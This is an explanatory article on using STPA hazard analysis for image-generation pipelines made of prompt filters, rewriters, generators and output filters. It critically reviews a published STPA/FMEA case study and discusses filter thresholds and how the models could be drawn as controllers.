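# STPA hazard analysis of image-generation pipelines built from several models

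## What is STPA, and what is a multi-model image pipeline?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm while its design can still change. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and her colleague John Thomas wrote the standard guide, the *STPA Handbook*. Leveson (2026) reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the aviation, defence and car industries use STPA widely, while chemical plants use it less.

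A multi-model image pipeline turns a typed request into a picture by running several machine-learning models one after another. One model checks the request, another may rewrite it, a third makes the picture, and a fourth checks the picture before the user sees it. STPA is worth trying on such a pipeline because it examines how the parts of a system work together, and what the user sees depends on how the models work together. However, STPA developed through work on brakes, reactors and cockpits, so it is not obvious that it carries over to image generation.

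### Why Leveson proposed a new accident model

Most older methods treat an accident as a chain of events in which a part breaks, the break makes something else go wrong, and eventually someone gets hurt. Prevention then means stronger parts, spare parts, and barriers between events. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson accepted that this works well for fairly simple systems whose physical components fail, but argued that it works much less well once software runs the system.

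The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost even though its sensors, software and engines all met their specifications. The software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs signalled touchdown. But unfolding the legs also produced a false touchdown signal. The engineers knew this but did not include it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. Other engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor, so it received the false signal and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

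Safety equipment can also contribute to an accident while working as designed. In 2014, operators at the Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, were restarting a reactor when an unforeseen chemical reaction began to produce gas. An automatic protection system closed, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare (the system that disposes of waste gas), but this also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. Leveson points out that no protective device failed.

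A second complaint about event chains is that the "cause" depends on who is investigating. In 1995 an American Airlines crew near Cali, Colombia, meant to steer for a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot typed "R" into the flight computer, as the paper chart suggested, but the computer used that code for a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations that all fit these facts, including pilot error, poor training and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases.

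Her alternative is STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. STAMP treats safety as a property of the whole system, which people and equipment maintain by enforcing constraints on the system's behavior, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a pressure limit in a reactor. A loss happens when the parts, acting together, break a constraint that nothing was adequately enforcing. Broken components still count as causes, but so do bad requirements, missing information, confused operators and managers who stopped listening. "Control" is a broad term in STAMP that includes interlocks, operating procedures, insurance and law.

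Adding a safeguard therefore does not automatically make a system safer, because the safeguard can interact badly with the other parts. Leveson (2004) mentions a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software to guard against software errors. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the code that managed the redundancy, while the control software itself worked perfectly.

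### The four steps, on a train door

STAMP is a theory of accidents, and STPA is the procedure built on it. The procedure has four steps. A small example that Thomas (2012) worked out in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, an automatic door controller on a train, is enough to show all of them. (Thomas wrote before the Handbook fixed the vocabulary, and called an unsafe control action a "hazardous" one.)

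The analyst starts with losses. A loss is damage to anything a stakeholder values and is not prepared to lose, such as a life, property, a mission, a reputation or private information. For the train door, Thomas lists three kinds of injury: a person falls out of the train, a closing door hits someone, or someone is trapped inside during an emergency. The stakeholders choose the losses, and the rest of the analysis depends on their choice. Choosing is easy enough with trains. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three AI systems, including a text-to-image tool. They point out that engineers have traditionally used STPA where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, but that people dispute the harms of AI.

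From the losses the analyst derives hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions outside it. The Handbook's illustration is a nuclear plant. Its designers cannot control the wind or move the nearby city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. The door system has three:

- H-1: the doors close on a person in the doorway.
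- H-2: the doors open while the train is moving or is not aligned with a platform.
- H-3: passengers or staff cannot get out during an emergency.

"The door sensor fails" is one possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. An analyst who includes it at this stage will tend to overlook the other causes. The analyst gets a safety constraint by inverting each hazard, such as "the doors must not close on a person in the doorway".

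The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what constrains what. A controller (a person, a team, a piece of software) sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. By convention, control actions point down the page and feedback points up. The door controller can command the doors to open, stop opening, close or stop closing. It receives feedback on the state of the doors and the doorway, and other inputs on whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency. An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas stress that it does not mean a command will be carried out, because commands get lost or ignored and the later steps have to allow for that.

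Inside each controller the diagram has two more things. The control algorithm is the rule by which the controller chooses an action. The process model is what the controller takes to be true of the thing it controls, and of anything else that bears on the choice. Thomas divides it into three: the current state of the process, the desired state, and the ways in which the state can change. When the controller is a person, engineers speak of a mental model. In ordinary software the process model usually sits in named variables that an engineer can read, such as one that records the doorway as clear or blocked. (A trained neural network has no such labelled variable, and that makes trouble for the method.)

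In the third step, the analyst identifies when each control action would be unsafe. An unsafe control action (UCA) is one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. A control action can be unsafe in four ways.

| Type of UCA | Example from the train door | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller does not provide the open command when passengers must evacuate | H-3 |
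| Provided | The controller provides the close command while a person is in the doorway | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller provides the close command after the train has started to move | H-2 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller stops opening the doors too soon during an emergency stop | H-3 |

Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. The last type applies only to actions with a duration. If an action involves a quantity, such as braking force, the analyst also considers too much, too little and the wrong direction, which all count as forms of "provided".

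A well-formed UCA has five parts. In the second row of the table, the source is the door controller, the type is "provides", the control action is the close command, the context is "while a person is in the doorway", and the link is to hazard H-1. The context matters most, because a command that was unsafe in every context would never have been included in the design. The context also has to describe actual conditions. "While the controller wrongly takes the doorway to be clear" is a bad context because it includes an explanation that belongs to the next step.

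A UCA stays on the list even if there is a safeguard elsewhere in the system, because STPA is a worst-case method and the analyst assumes that the safeguard may not work. An action counts as unsafe only if it leads to a listed hazard. When Thomas's controller leaves the doors shut at an ordinary platform stop, that is not a UCA, but it would be if inconvenience to passengers were listed as a loss.

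Thomas also gave this step a formal version. It writes a UCA as a source *S*, a type *T*, a control action *CA* and a context *C*, plus the hazard that results. A context is a combination of values of the variables that the hazards mention. For the open command these are the train's motion (moving or stopped), an emergency (yes or no) and the train's position (at a platform or not), which makes eight combinations, and the analyst judges each. Let *HP* be true when providing the action in that context causes a hazard, let *HNP* be true when withholding it does, and let *R* be true when the controller must act. Then

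*HP* ⇒ not *R*, and *HNP* ⇒ *R*.

If *HP* and *HNP* both hold for the same action in the same context, no rule *R* can satisfy both conditions, and the design or its requirements must be changed. A fire on a moving train could be such a case, because people may die whether the doors are opened or kept shut. Thomas avoids this conflict by assuming that passengers can walk through to the next carriage. The algebra can be used to find such conflicts but not to resolve them.

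The fourth step asks why. A loss scenario describes the causes that could bring about a UCA, or that could stop a safe command from taking effect (the controller sends "stop closing" and the motor does not respond). For the first kind the Handbook gives four places to look:

- the controller itself breaks down;
- its control algorithm is inadequate;
- another controller sends it an unsafe instruction;
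- its process model is wrong.

A process model can go wrong because the feedback is incorrect, because it arrives late or never, because the controller misinterprets or ignores correct feedback, or because the designers never provided the feedback.

Suppose the door controller detects obstructions with a single light beam at knee height, and a passenger on the platform reaches an arm in well above the beam to hold the door. The beam stays unbroken, so the variable for the doorway still reads "clear". The control algorithm is designed to close the doors at departure time if the doorway is clear, so it issues the close command and the door shuts on the arm. This is the UCA in the second row of the table, and it leads to H-1 even though no component has failed. A more reliable beam would not have helped, so the scenario calls for a new requirement that the controller must have feedback about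 the whole height of the doorway.

### How STPA differs from FMEA

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which dates from the late 1940s, works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the parts of a system, considers how each could fail, and traces the causes and effects of each failure. A variant called FMECA adds a criticality rating based on the severity and probability of the effect, and many companies include similar scores in FMEA itself. In the train door example, FMEA would identify a beam sensor stuck on "clear", but probably not the arm above the beam, because in that case the sensor is working correctly. FMEA also considers one failure at a time and spends as much effort on harmless failures as on dangerous ones. STPA starts from the losses and works down, so the analyst has less reason to spend time on harmless failures, but the results don't include probabilities. Leveson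 defends this by redefining risk. In STAMP, risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the constraints, not on how likely failures are. A team with two hundred UCAs and a month to fix them can therefore rank them by the losses they lead to, but STPA provides no way to rank them by how often they will happen.

It is harder to say how much better STPA does in practice. The Handbook states that in every evaluation against older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more. Leveson is more guarded in her 2026 paper, at least about HAZOP, a method common in chemical plants that looks for deviations from intended operation. She writes that few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist and that the published ones have weaknesses. The one she rates highest concerns a fertiliser plant that had suffered a hydrogen fire. An expert HAZOP team had analysed the design before the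 plant opened and produced 436 recommended actions, none of which dealt with the valve behaviour that contributed to the fire. An STPA team less than half the size found that behaviour in less than half the time, without knowing about the incident. The result is impressive, but it comes from a single plant, and Leveson, who reports it, invented the theory behind STPA.

### What happens to a request for a picture

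In the simplest arrangement, a user's request passes through four models. First, the prompt filter, a classifier or sometimes just a list of forbidden words, checks the user's text. The prompt rewriter, a language model, then expands or alters the text, because image models tend to do better with a detailed paragraph than with "a doctor at work". The image generator turns the rewritten text into a picture, and the output filter, another classifier, checks the picture before the user sees it. The serving code, which is ordinary software, calls the models in order and acts on their results.

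The image generator is usually a diffusion model. To train one, developers take captioned pictures, mix random noise into them in varying amounts, and train a neural network to predict the noise that they added. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise. The network estimates which part of it is noise, the software subtracts a little of that estimate, and the two repeat this, often dozens of times, until an image is left. The prompt enters as a list of numbers that a separate text model computes from the words, and the network takes those numbers into account in every estimate. Most systems then strengthen the effect of the prompt by making two estimates at each step, one with the prompt (ε_prompt) and one without it (ε_blank), and exaggerating the difference:

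ε = ε_blank + *w* × (ε_prompt − ε_blank)

When the guidance weight *w* is 1, this is just the estimate with the prompt. Larger values make pictures match the prompt more closely but somewhat less varied. No step in this loop checks the picture against rules about what it may show. The prompt only makes some pictures more likely. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture, so an output filter may pass one and block the next.

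A classifier filter produces a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely the text or image is to break the rules. The serving code compares the score with a threshold that somebody has chosen and refuses anything above it. A harmless item that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and a harmful one that scores below it is a false negative. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, a low threshold might catch 95 of them but also flag 2% of the harmless ones, which is 198 prompts, or about two thirds of all refusals. A higher threshold might wrongly flag only 50 but let 20 harmful prompts through instead of 5. Only a better classifier reduces both errors at once. As with the passengers at the platform, the list of losses determines whether an analyst counts the 198 wrongful refusals as a safety problem.

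Real products depart from this plain chain. OpenAI (2025) describes the image generator built into GPT-4o as autoregressive, unlike the company's earlier DALL·E, which was a diffusion model. An autoregressive generator produces an image piece by piece, conditioning each piece on the earlier ones. In that product, the chat model was the first safeguard because it could decline to call the image generator. Not every product has a separate rewriter, either. The closest equivalent in ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, is a thinking mode that, according to OpenAI, develops a basic prompt before the system makes the image.

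OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes the order of the checks in a recent product. (OpenAI has since published a card for version 2.6 on its *Deployment safety* page.) A language model first checks the request against policy and can refuse it. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then examines all text and images going into the generator and the finished picture coming out. OpenAI tested the whole chain on prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. With the main 2.5 model, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe picture that reached the user. That last figure was 1.64% for the previous version, but the difference is not statistically significant.

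The averages hide large differences between categories in how much the pipeline relies on its checks. On sexual prompts, only 10.4% of attempts ended in a safe picture and the checks stopped 89.1%. On political prompts, the figures were 90.4% and 9.2%. The card has no matching figure for harmless requests that the checks refused, and even a small rate would matter at this scale. The Next Web reports that OpenAI puts its output at more than 3 billion images a week. If the output filter wrongly withheld one harmless picture in a thousand, that would come to about 3 million a week.

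Measured error rates like these are hard to fit into STPA, which does not use probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that software does not fail at random, so a failure probability for it means little. A classifier is software too, but it does have an error rate on any given set of prompts, and ignoring it would be a mistake. Combining error rates can be misleading, however. Two filters that each miss 5% of harmful requests would together miss 0.25% if their mistakes were independent. Thomas cites the two O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers had counted as independent backups before both failed on the same cold morning. Two filters trained on similar examples can likewise miss the same requests, and a user whose prompt is blocked by the first filter can reword it and try again.

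## What have published STPA studies of image generators found?

Only one STPA analysis of an image generator appears to have been published so far. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied both STPA and FMEA to the kind of text-to-image tool that artists use. *From Silos to Systems*, also by Rismani and colleagues, reports the same case alongside two medical ones. The analysis found plausible problems in how teams inside a company hand work to one another. It has no results on how one model affects the next, although STPA is meant to find problems of that sort, such as two filters in a chain missing the same requests.

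### What went into the analysis

The researchers, from McGill University and Google Research, analysed a typical image generator rather than any one company's product. They based this on workshops with 15 artists from six countries who already used image generators in their work, hour-long interviews with eight people who had built, evaluated or managed the release of such models, and material that developers had published. One workshop session began with a presentation on social harms, which may have influenced some of the social findings.

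The lead author then carried out the analyses alone, and three co-authors commented on drafts. Each method took 10 to 12 hours for each of the three scopes, or 60 to 72 hours for all six analyses. Four of the six authors had used the two methods in training or in industry, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The authors call the result a proof of concept and warn against reading it as a complete hazard analysis.

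The first scope, data processing, covers the filtering that turns a raw collection of captioned pictures into a training set. The second, integration, covers connecting a generator to its filters in a product. The third, use, follows a filmmaker who makes storyboards with the product for a client's video. All three share six losses, which the authors formulated from what artists and developers said they valued: loss of creativity (L1), diversity (L2), accessibility (L3), efficiency (L4), quality (L5) and reputation (L6). The hazards differ because the system has a different purpose in each scope.

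| Scope | Hazards | UCAs from STPA | Failure modes from FMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | H1: the training set contains low-quality pairs of text and image. H2: it contains harmful content. H3: it is not diverse. | 22 | 22 |
| Integration | H1: the image does not match the prompt. H2: the system cannot generate an image. H3: the image is unsafe, for example because it has adult content. | 16 | 14 |
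| Use | H1: the artist cannot create a video. H2: the video does not meet the client's requirements. H3: the video spreads false and harmful information. | 9 | 11 |

Both columns add up to 47. The equal totals mean little, because neither list was meant to be complete and an analyst can always split one entry into two. The problems that appear in only one list are more useful to look at.

### Preparing the training data

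FMEA needs a list of steps, and the lead author took six from the published data card for Parti, Google's image generator. The steps remove sensitive records, non-English text, adult images, text associated with adult content, captions that fit their picture badly, and captions that are mostly numbers. In 18 of the 22 failure modes, a filter does nothing, catches too little or catches too much. The other four are side effects. For example, a filter for non-English text may also remove English words that are new or that only certain groups use. New words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups could end up with a generator that does not recognise their words. Rismani and colleagues found this failure with both FMEA and STPA, and had not seen it discussed before.

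FMEA also produced a ranking of failures, whereas the 22 UCAs were linked to hazards but not scored. The lead author rated each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three ratings. A complete failure to filter sensitive data scored 80 (10 × 4 × 2). A partial failure scored 315 because it is more likely and harder to detect. These scores are one person's estimates, but a team can at least use them to decide which failures to address first.

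The STPA analysis started with the people involved, and its control structure for this scope contains two teams and the automated filtering. The responsible ML (machine learning) team decides what a good training set looks like and what the law and ethics require, and the product team develops the models. The lead author examined four control actions: setting requirements for the filtering, setting requirements for the dataset, designing new filters and choosing thresholds. This produced a UCA that FMEA had not, in which the responsible ML team provides the filtering requirements too late for the product team to build the filters. This UCA leads to all three hazards.

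FMEA came close to identifying the problem of late filter requirements. One of the causes it lists for unfiltered sensitive data is that nobody had required a filter. But the first of its six steps is already filtering, so it has no step in which two teams agree on requirements, and no entry for requirements that arrive late. An FMEA analyst could have added such a step, but nothing in the data card would have suggested it. With STPA, the analyst has to ask who constrains the filters and, because of the third type of UCA, whether those constraints come at the wrong time.

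In the fourth step of the analysis, which appears only in the later write-up, Rismani and colleagues give reasons for the delay. The responsible ML team may have too many reviews waiting, or the product team may not have explained what the product is for, leaving the responsible ML team to rely on generic guidelines that don't fit it. These explanations are plausible, but the interviews were about how people work in general, and no one checked whether such delays had let harmful data into a real training set.

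The 2023 paper describes only two of the 22 UCAs in full. A UCA is by definition an action that leads to a hazard, so each of the 22 was bound to be linked to at least one. The paper nevertheless reports this as a result and presents it as a sign that STPA accounts for how hazards connect.

### Making a video for a client

In the use scope, the client gives requirements to the filmmaker, the filmmaker gives prompts to the product, and the finished video conveys a message to its viewers. STPA identified three unsafe control actions for the client, four for the filmmaker and two for the video. The client may give vague or overly restrictive requirements, or give good ones too late. The filmmaker may put the words in a prompt in an order that does not suit the product, or give up after a few disappointing pictures.

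The FMEA covered the filmmaker's own work. It found that artists may be unable to write prompts in their native language, and that a filmmaker may select a picture that is harmful to a particular audience. The STPA list doesn't include the second problem, because selecting a picture is not one of its control actions. The FMEA has nothing about the client, but the lead author had first listed seven steps, including sharing the storyboards with the client and working in the feedback, and then kept only the three from entering a prompt to selecting a picture. Within this scope, the results differ mostly because the analyst applied the two methods to different material, so they don't show that STPA is better at identifying problems involving clients.

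The table of nine UCAs has a column for a fourth hazard that the paper never defines. The table links the only UCA about spreading misinformation to this hazard instead of H3, the hazard about false information. The table probably dates from an earlier list of hazards.

One row in this table matters for a pipeline because it records over-blocking as something the filmmaker fails to do. Its control action is "provide prompts", its type is "not providing", and its context is that the filmmaker cannot provide prompts because the product blocks them. But the filmmaker has a prompt and wants to use it, and the prompt filter stops the work by refusing it. To record that refusal as a UCA, the analyst would have to treat the filter as a controller with actions of its own.

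### Connecting the models

The integration scope is the one that ought to do this. Its system resembles the public demos that OpenAI and Stability AI had released by then. It has a generator that makes 16 pictures per prompt and filters that check prompts and outputs for adult content, but no prompt rewriter.

For FMEA, the lead author treated the three models as parts with one function each and found 14 failure modes. For example, the prompt filter may recognise English but miss Arabic typed in Latin letters. It may reject harmless prompts because their words often occur near harmful ones. A filter that follows the social norms of one group may serve another group badly. The generator may be slow, which harms nobody directly but hurts the company's reputation. In this analysis, rejecting harmless prompts (which scored 245) was nearly as serious as letting inappropriate ones through (294).

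The STPA results for the same scope look quite different. These are the eight UCAs that Rismani and colleagues print in their appendix, slightly shortened:

| | Controller and controlled process | Control action | Type | Context | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Responsible ML team → prompt filter | Set threshold | Not provided | Old thresholds stay in use | H2, H3 |
| 2 | Responsible ML team → prompt filter | Set threshold | Provided | The thresholds are inappropriate | H2, H3 |
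| 3 | Responsible ML team → prompt filter | Design new filters | Too late | The filters are not ready for the launch | H3 |
| 4 | Responsible ML team → prompt filter | Design new filters | Provided | The filters block most prompts that users want | H2 |
| 5 | Product team → generator | Set design parameters | Not provided | Pictures are poor and do not match the text | H1 |
| 6 | Product team → generator | Set constraints on shapes, colours and so on | Provided | Users cannot make the pictures they want | H2 |
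| 7 | Responsible ML team → output filter | Set threshold | Not provided | Old thresholds stay in use | H3 |
| 8 | Responsible ML team → output filter | Design new filters | Too late | The product team gets the filters too late | H3 |

Some of these are useful. Rows 1 and 7 describe an easy mistake, since a threshold that worked in one product can be wrong for the next one's users. In the later write-up, Rismani and colleagues suggest that a team might leave the threshold alone because it is short of time, it is unclear who owns the setting, or nobody on the team knows how to change a component that someone else built. Row 6 has a different kind of cause. A product team worried about lawsuits or bad press may restrict the generator more than it needs to.

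The best finding of the scope is that the product team gets no feedback from the output filter. The lead author was looking for causes of a badly chosen constraint on the generator and found that the control structure had no arrow from the filter back to the product team. The product team tunes the generator, but the responsible ML team designs the filters, and the product team does not see what the filters catch. If the output filter withheld nine out of ten pictures of people on a beach, the product team would not know there was a problem, so it would have no reason to retrain the generator to make fewer borderline pictures or to ask for a better filter.

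FMEA missed this. In its column for how the company would detect each failure of the prompt filter, the printed entries all list the product team's monitoring of user feedback. That works when the filter refuses a harmless prompt and the user complains. It works much less well when the filter lets through a prompt for a forbidden picture, because the user who wanted that picture has no reason to complain. An analyst using FMEA checks whether a control exists for each failure, and user feedback counts as one. In STPA, drawing the feedback arrows makes the analyst ask who receives which information, so the missing channel is easy to see.

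Rows 2 and 5 of the table are weaker. The only context in row 2 is that the thresholds are inappropriate. A more helpful version would be "the responsible ML team provides a threshold tuned on English prompts when many users write in Arabic", because a requirement follows directly from it. Row 5 gives a result (poor pictures) instead of a context.

The analysis also has gaps that the method should have exposed. Duration doesn't matter when setting a threshold or designing a filter, so three of the four types of UCA apply. With six control actions, that makes 18 combinations to consider, and the table fills eight. Not every combination has to produce a UCA, but some of the missing ones clearly would. Row 4 covers a prompt filter that is too strict, but no row covers an output filter that withholds harmless pictures, even though that leads directly to H2. Both UCAs listed for the output filter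 end in an unsafe picture reaching the user.

The reported count of 16 UCAs for this scope is also in doubt, because the appendix table presented as the full list has only eight rows. A second table, whose title assigns it to data processing, repeats the same eight, so someone may have counted them twice. Rismani and colleagues repeat the 16 in the later write-up, but the loss scenarios they cite by number go no higher than 8 and correspond to the eight rows. If the correct count is eight, FMEA found more problems in this scope than STPA did, 14 against 8, and the two methods no longer tie at 47 overall.

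The largest gap is the lack of control actions from one model to another. Every arrow in the table's second column runs from a team of people to the prompt filter, the generator or the output filter, even though the paper calls these three models "automated controllers". The eight missing UCAs, if they exist, would not change this, because according to the text, the lead author examined six control actions, all from the two human teams to the three models.

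This is a serious limitation, because Rismani and colleagues present interactions between the models in a product as one of the things they analysed, when they analysed how people configure each model separately. That analysis was worth doing, and it produced the point about feedback. However, the study did not test whether STPA can find hazards that arise between the models while the product is running, so it is not evidence that STPA would succeed or fail at this.

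### The same case in PHASE

Rismani and colleagues first posted *From Silos to Systems* on 29 October 2024, and the current version dates from 2026. The paper introduces PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline that explains STPA to people who build machine-learning products and have no training in system safety. The first abstract said that STPA's concepts and steps "readily apply" to AI with a few adaptations. The current abstract is a little more cautious, stressing that they need adaptations and that these depend on the kind of AI.

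The guideline is based on three cases. The first is a linear regression model that warns doctors in a Dutch hospital that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The second is a reinforcement-learning system, under development in Canada, that sets how much insulin an artificial pancreas gives a patient. The third is the filmmaker's image generator, with the same 15 artists, eight interviews and counts of 22, 16 and 9 UCAs. PHASE therefore adds new evidence about using STPA on AI systems in general, but not on image generators.

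Unlike the image case, the medical cases include UCAs in which one automated component commands another. In the artificial pancreas, the learning agent sets how much insulin a pump delivers and when, and one UCA is the agent setting too large a dose. The analysis found 17 UCAs in that part of the system. So the lead author was willing to treat a trained model as a controller when it plainly commanded another component. However, an insulin pump is not a trained model, and the command "deliver this dose" is much easier to recognise as control than a prompt that one model passes to the next.

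If doctors are free to ignore the sepsis alarm, Rismani and colleagues draw it as feedback to the doctor, who sits at the top of the diagram. If the hospital requires doctors to use the warning system, the diagram puts the system above the doctor and shows the alarm as a control action. Rismani and colleagues seem less certain about the image pipeline. The main text lists the filters and the generator as controlled processes, while the supplement still calls them automated controllers, as the 2023 paper did.

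From the three cases the authors sort UCAs into three groups:

- functional ones, in which the controller malfunctions (the pump does not release enough insulin);
- poor design decisions or misuse (a developer picks a bad filter threshold);
- failures of communication or coordination (the developers receive the wrong safety requirements, or get them too late to act on them before launch).

They found the first group to be the most common. But none of the eight printed UCAs for the image product belongs there, because the controllers in that analysis are teams, which make bad decisions or communicate too late. The grouping also mixes two steps that STPA deliberately separates. In the fourth step, analysts look for causes, including whether a controller malfunctioned. If they already sort UCAs by malfunction in the third step, they can more easily overlook a component that works as designed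 and still does the wrong thing, like the door controller that shut on the passenger's arm.

The guideline also recommends that analysts update the analysis as the system changes. A developer may retrain a generator after launch, or a learning agent may adjust its behavior during use. The guideline's instructions for finding UCAs warn that a generative model can develop new abilities, which may amount to new control actions. This warning makes sense for image products. Suppose a company tunes its output filter for nudity, then installs a new generator that can draw legible text. The unchanged filter doesn't check text, so it lets through a picture of an insulting poster. An analyst who had finished the control structure before the upgrade would have to revise it.

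The guideline's advice on the first diagram suits a pipeline less well. It recommends starting with three or four controllers and controlled processes and four or five control actions, then refining the diagram later. The chain in an image product already has a user, serving code and four models, not counting the teams that configure them. A beginner who follows the advice has to leave something out, and the image case suggests this may be the arrows between the models.

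The authors tried PHASE with students in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems and presented it at workshops. They say this helped them validate and improve the guideline, but they report no results. They don't say how many students took part, what the students found, or whether the students agreed with one another. A class is an ideal place to measure agreement, because one could give the same product to 20 students and count how many UCAs appear on more than one list.

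### How much depends on the analyst?

Two write-ups of the same case allow a small consistency check. The team, the interviews and the six losses are the same in both, so the links from hazards to losses should be the same too. The links match for integration and use, but they differ for two of the three data-processing hazards.

| Hazard in data processing | Losses in *Beyond the ML Model* | Losses in PHASE |
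|---|---|---|
| H1: low-quality pairs | Creativity, efficiency, quality, reputation | The same |
| H2: harmful content | Accessibility, quality, reputation | Diversity, accessibility, reputation |
| H3: not diverse | Diversity, accessibility, efficiency, reputation | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, reputation |

Only four of the 54 possible links between the six losses and nine hazards changed across the three scopes. Rismani and colleagues do not explain the changes, which may be corrections. But the changes would matter to a team that ranks its UCAs by the losses they lead to. For example, if a company cares most about diversity, it would rank the UCAs that let harmful content into the training data lower under the 2023 links, where that content does not lead to a loss of diversity, than under the PHASE links, where it does.

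Neither version is obviously wrong, because harmful content might or might not drive away some groups of artists and make the product less diverse. The definition of a hazard does not settle this, since almost any bad state of a training set can lead to almost any of these six losses in bad enough circumstances. A train door closing on a person can clearly injure them, but with losses as broad as "creativity" and "quality", the analyst has to decide how far to follow a chain of consequences.

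Another example is one of the two data-processing UCAs that the 2023 paper sets out in full, in which a filter for non-English data removes so much that the training set becomes small. The lead author linked this to low quality but not to a lack of diversity, which many people would have chosen first.

These are changes within a single team, led by the same person both times. Analysts with different backgrounds would presumably differ more, including over which controllers to draw and which UCAs to write down, and those disagreements would affect the analysis more than a disagreement over a ticked box. Rismani and colleagues accept that analysts' views and values affect the result. They recommend that several analysts, chosen to be different from one another, work separately and compare their lists, but they did not do this for the image generator. They found missing feedback between teams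 in all three of their cases. This may be a common problem in AI development, but the same lead author looked for it each time, so the agreement between cases is not independent support.

The team did check its results against the existing literature. It counted problems that others had already described in favour of the analysis and reported the rest as potentially new, which makes it hard for any entry to count against the method. A better test would be to have analysts study a product without seeing its record of real incidents, then count how many of those incidents their UCAs cover. The STPA team at the fertiliser plant worked in a similar way, without knowing about the fire.

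### Newer work on other AI systems

Since 2023, researchers have applied STPA to several other kinds of AI, but there seems to be no newer STPA of an image, video or multimodal generator. Two of the recent papers deal with loss of control, the risk that people can no longer constrain what AI systems do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) says that each AI may operate exactly as trained and still contribute to a hazard. This applies equally to a chain of image models. The paper also says that UCAs of timing and duration will be especially difficult, because AI can act much faster than the people who supervise it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) follows the standard method, with the same four steps and four types of UCA.

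*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a running example closer to a product, a system in which language models call other software. The analysis checks whether a control action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or cut short, and uses a language model to suggest problems under each heading, which worked well. But the control action in the worked example is "data scientists modify the language models", so here too people are controlling a model.

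Language models could at least make the work more thorough. In the tool from *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of UCA, and a language model fills in the slots. Such a tool would have created a slot in the integration scope for the output filter withholding harmless pictures. The tool comes with starter packs of common losses, hazards and controllers for cars, medicine, aviation and industry, but not for media generation. The user must also supply the candidate control actions at the start. If the user lists only what the teams do to the models, the software will cover every type of UCA for those actions but miss what the prompt filter does to the generator.

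## What counts as control when one model passes its output to another?

An STPA covers only the control actions in its diagram, so the diagram for an image product needs to show how the models affect one another. Most engineering teams already have a pipeline diagram, but it is not yet a control structure, because its arrows show only how data moves from one model to the next and not what constrains what.

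In PHASE, Rismani and colleagues map inputs and outputs separately from control actions to keep data and constraints apart. A training set, for example, is an input. Data that does not constrain its receiver is therefore not a control action, however much the receiver depends on it. The finished picture is clearly not a control action, because it gives the output filter something to score without limiting how the filter scores it. The rewritten prompt is harder to classify because it is both data and an instruction.

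PHASE also allows a component's role to change with context. The sepsis alarm, for example, becomes a controller once doctors have to follow it. So the same product can have more than one defensible control structure, and the choice affects which UCAs an analyst finds.

### Three drawings of the same product

Suppose a nurse types "a picture for a clinic leaflet showing how to check your breasts for lumps". The prompt filter scores the text 0.3 for sexual content, below its threshold of 0.6, so the request goes ahead. The rewriter, which its developers trained to write vivid prompts, turns the request into one for a realistic photograph in soft morning light, and the generator makes one. The output filter scores the photograph 0.8, above its threshold of 0.7, so the nurse receives the message "Sorry, I can't help with that" instead of a picture, even though every model did what its developers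 built it to do. A plain line drawing would have scored 0.4 and suited the leaflet better. (The numbers are invented.)

In drawing (a), teams control the models. Rismani and colleagues drew the product this way in 2023. The people they consulted reported little ability to interpret or control what a text-to-image model does while it runs, so the researchers drew their boundaries around development and around use, where people do have control. For the nurse's request, (a) yields a sensible UCA: the safety team sets a nudity threshold of 0.7 when people use the product for medical pictures. The obvious remedy is a higher threshold, but that would also release more of the pictures the filter is meant to stop. A better remedy would be a rewriter that doesn't turn leaflet illustrations into photographs. But (a) has no arrow for what the rewriter does during a request. At most, it has one for the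 product team's instructions to the rewriter, which may be months old and not cover leaflets.

Drawing (b) makes each filter a controller of the generator. Engineers often talk this way ("the filter blocked it"), and the drawing does show events within a single request. The arrow from the prompt filter is easy to defend, because a refused prompt produces no picture. The arrow from the output filter is a mistake, because that filter runs after the generator has finished, and withholding the picture doesn't affect the generator or the next picture it makes. At that point the product is restricting delivery to the user. An analyst who draws the arrow will write entries like "the output filter blocks the generator after it has made the picture", which describes what happens every time the filter works as intended.

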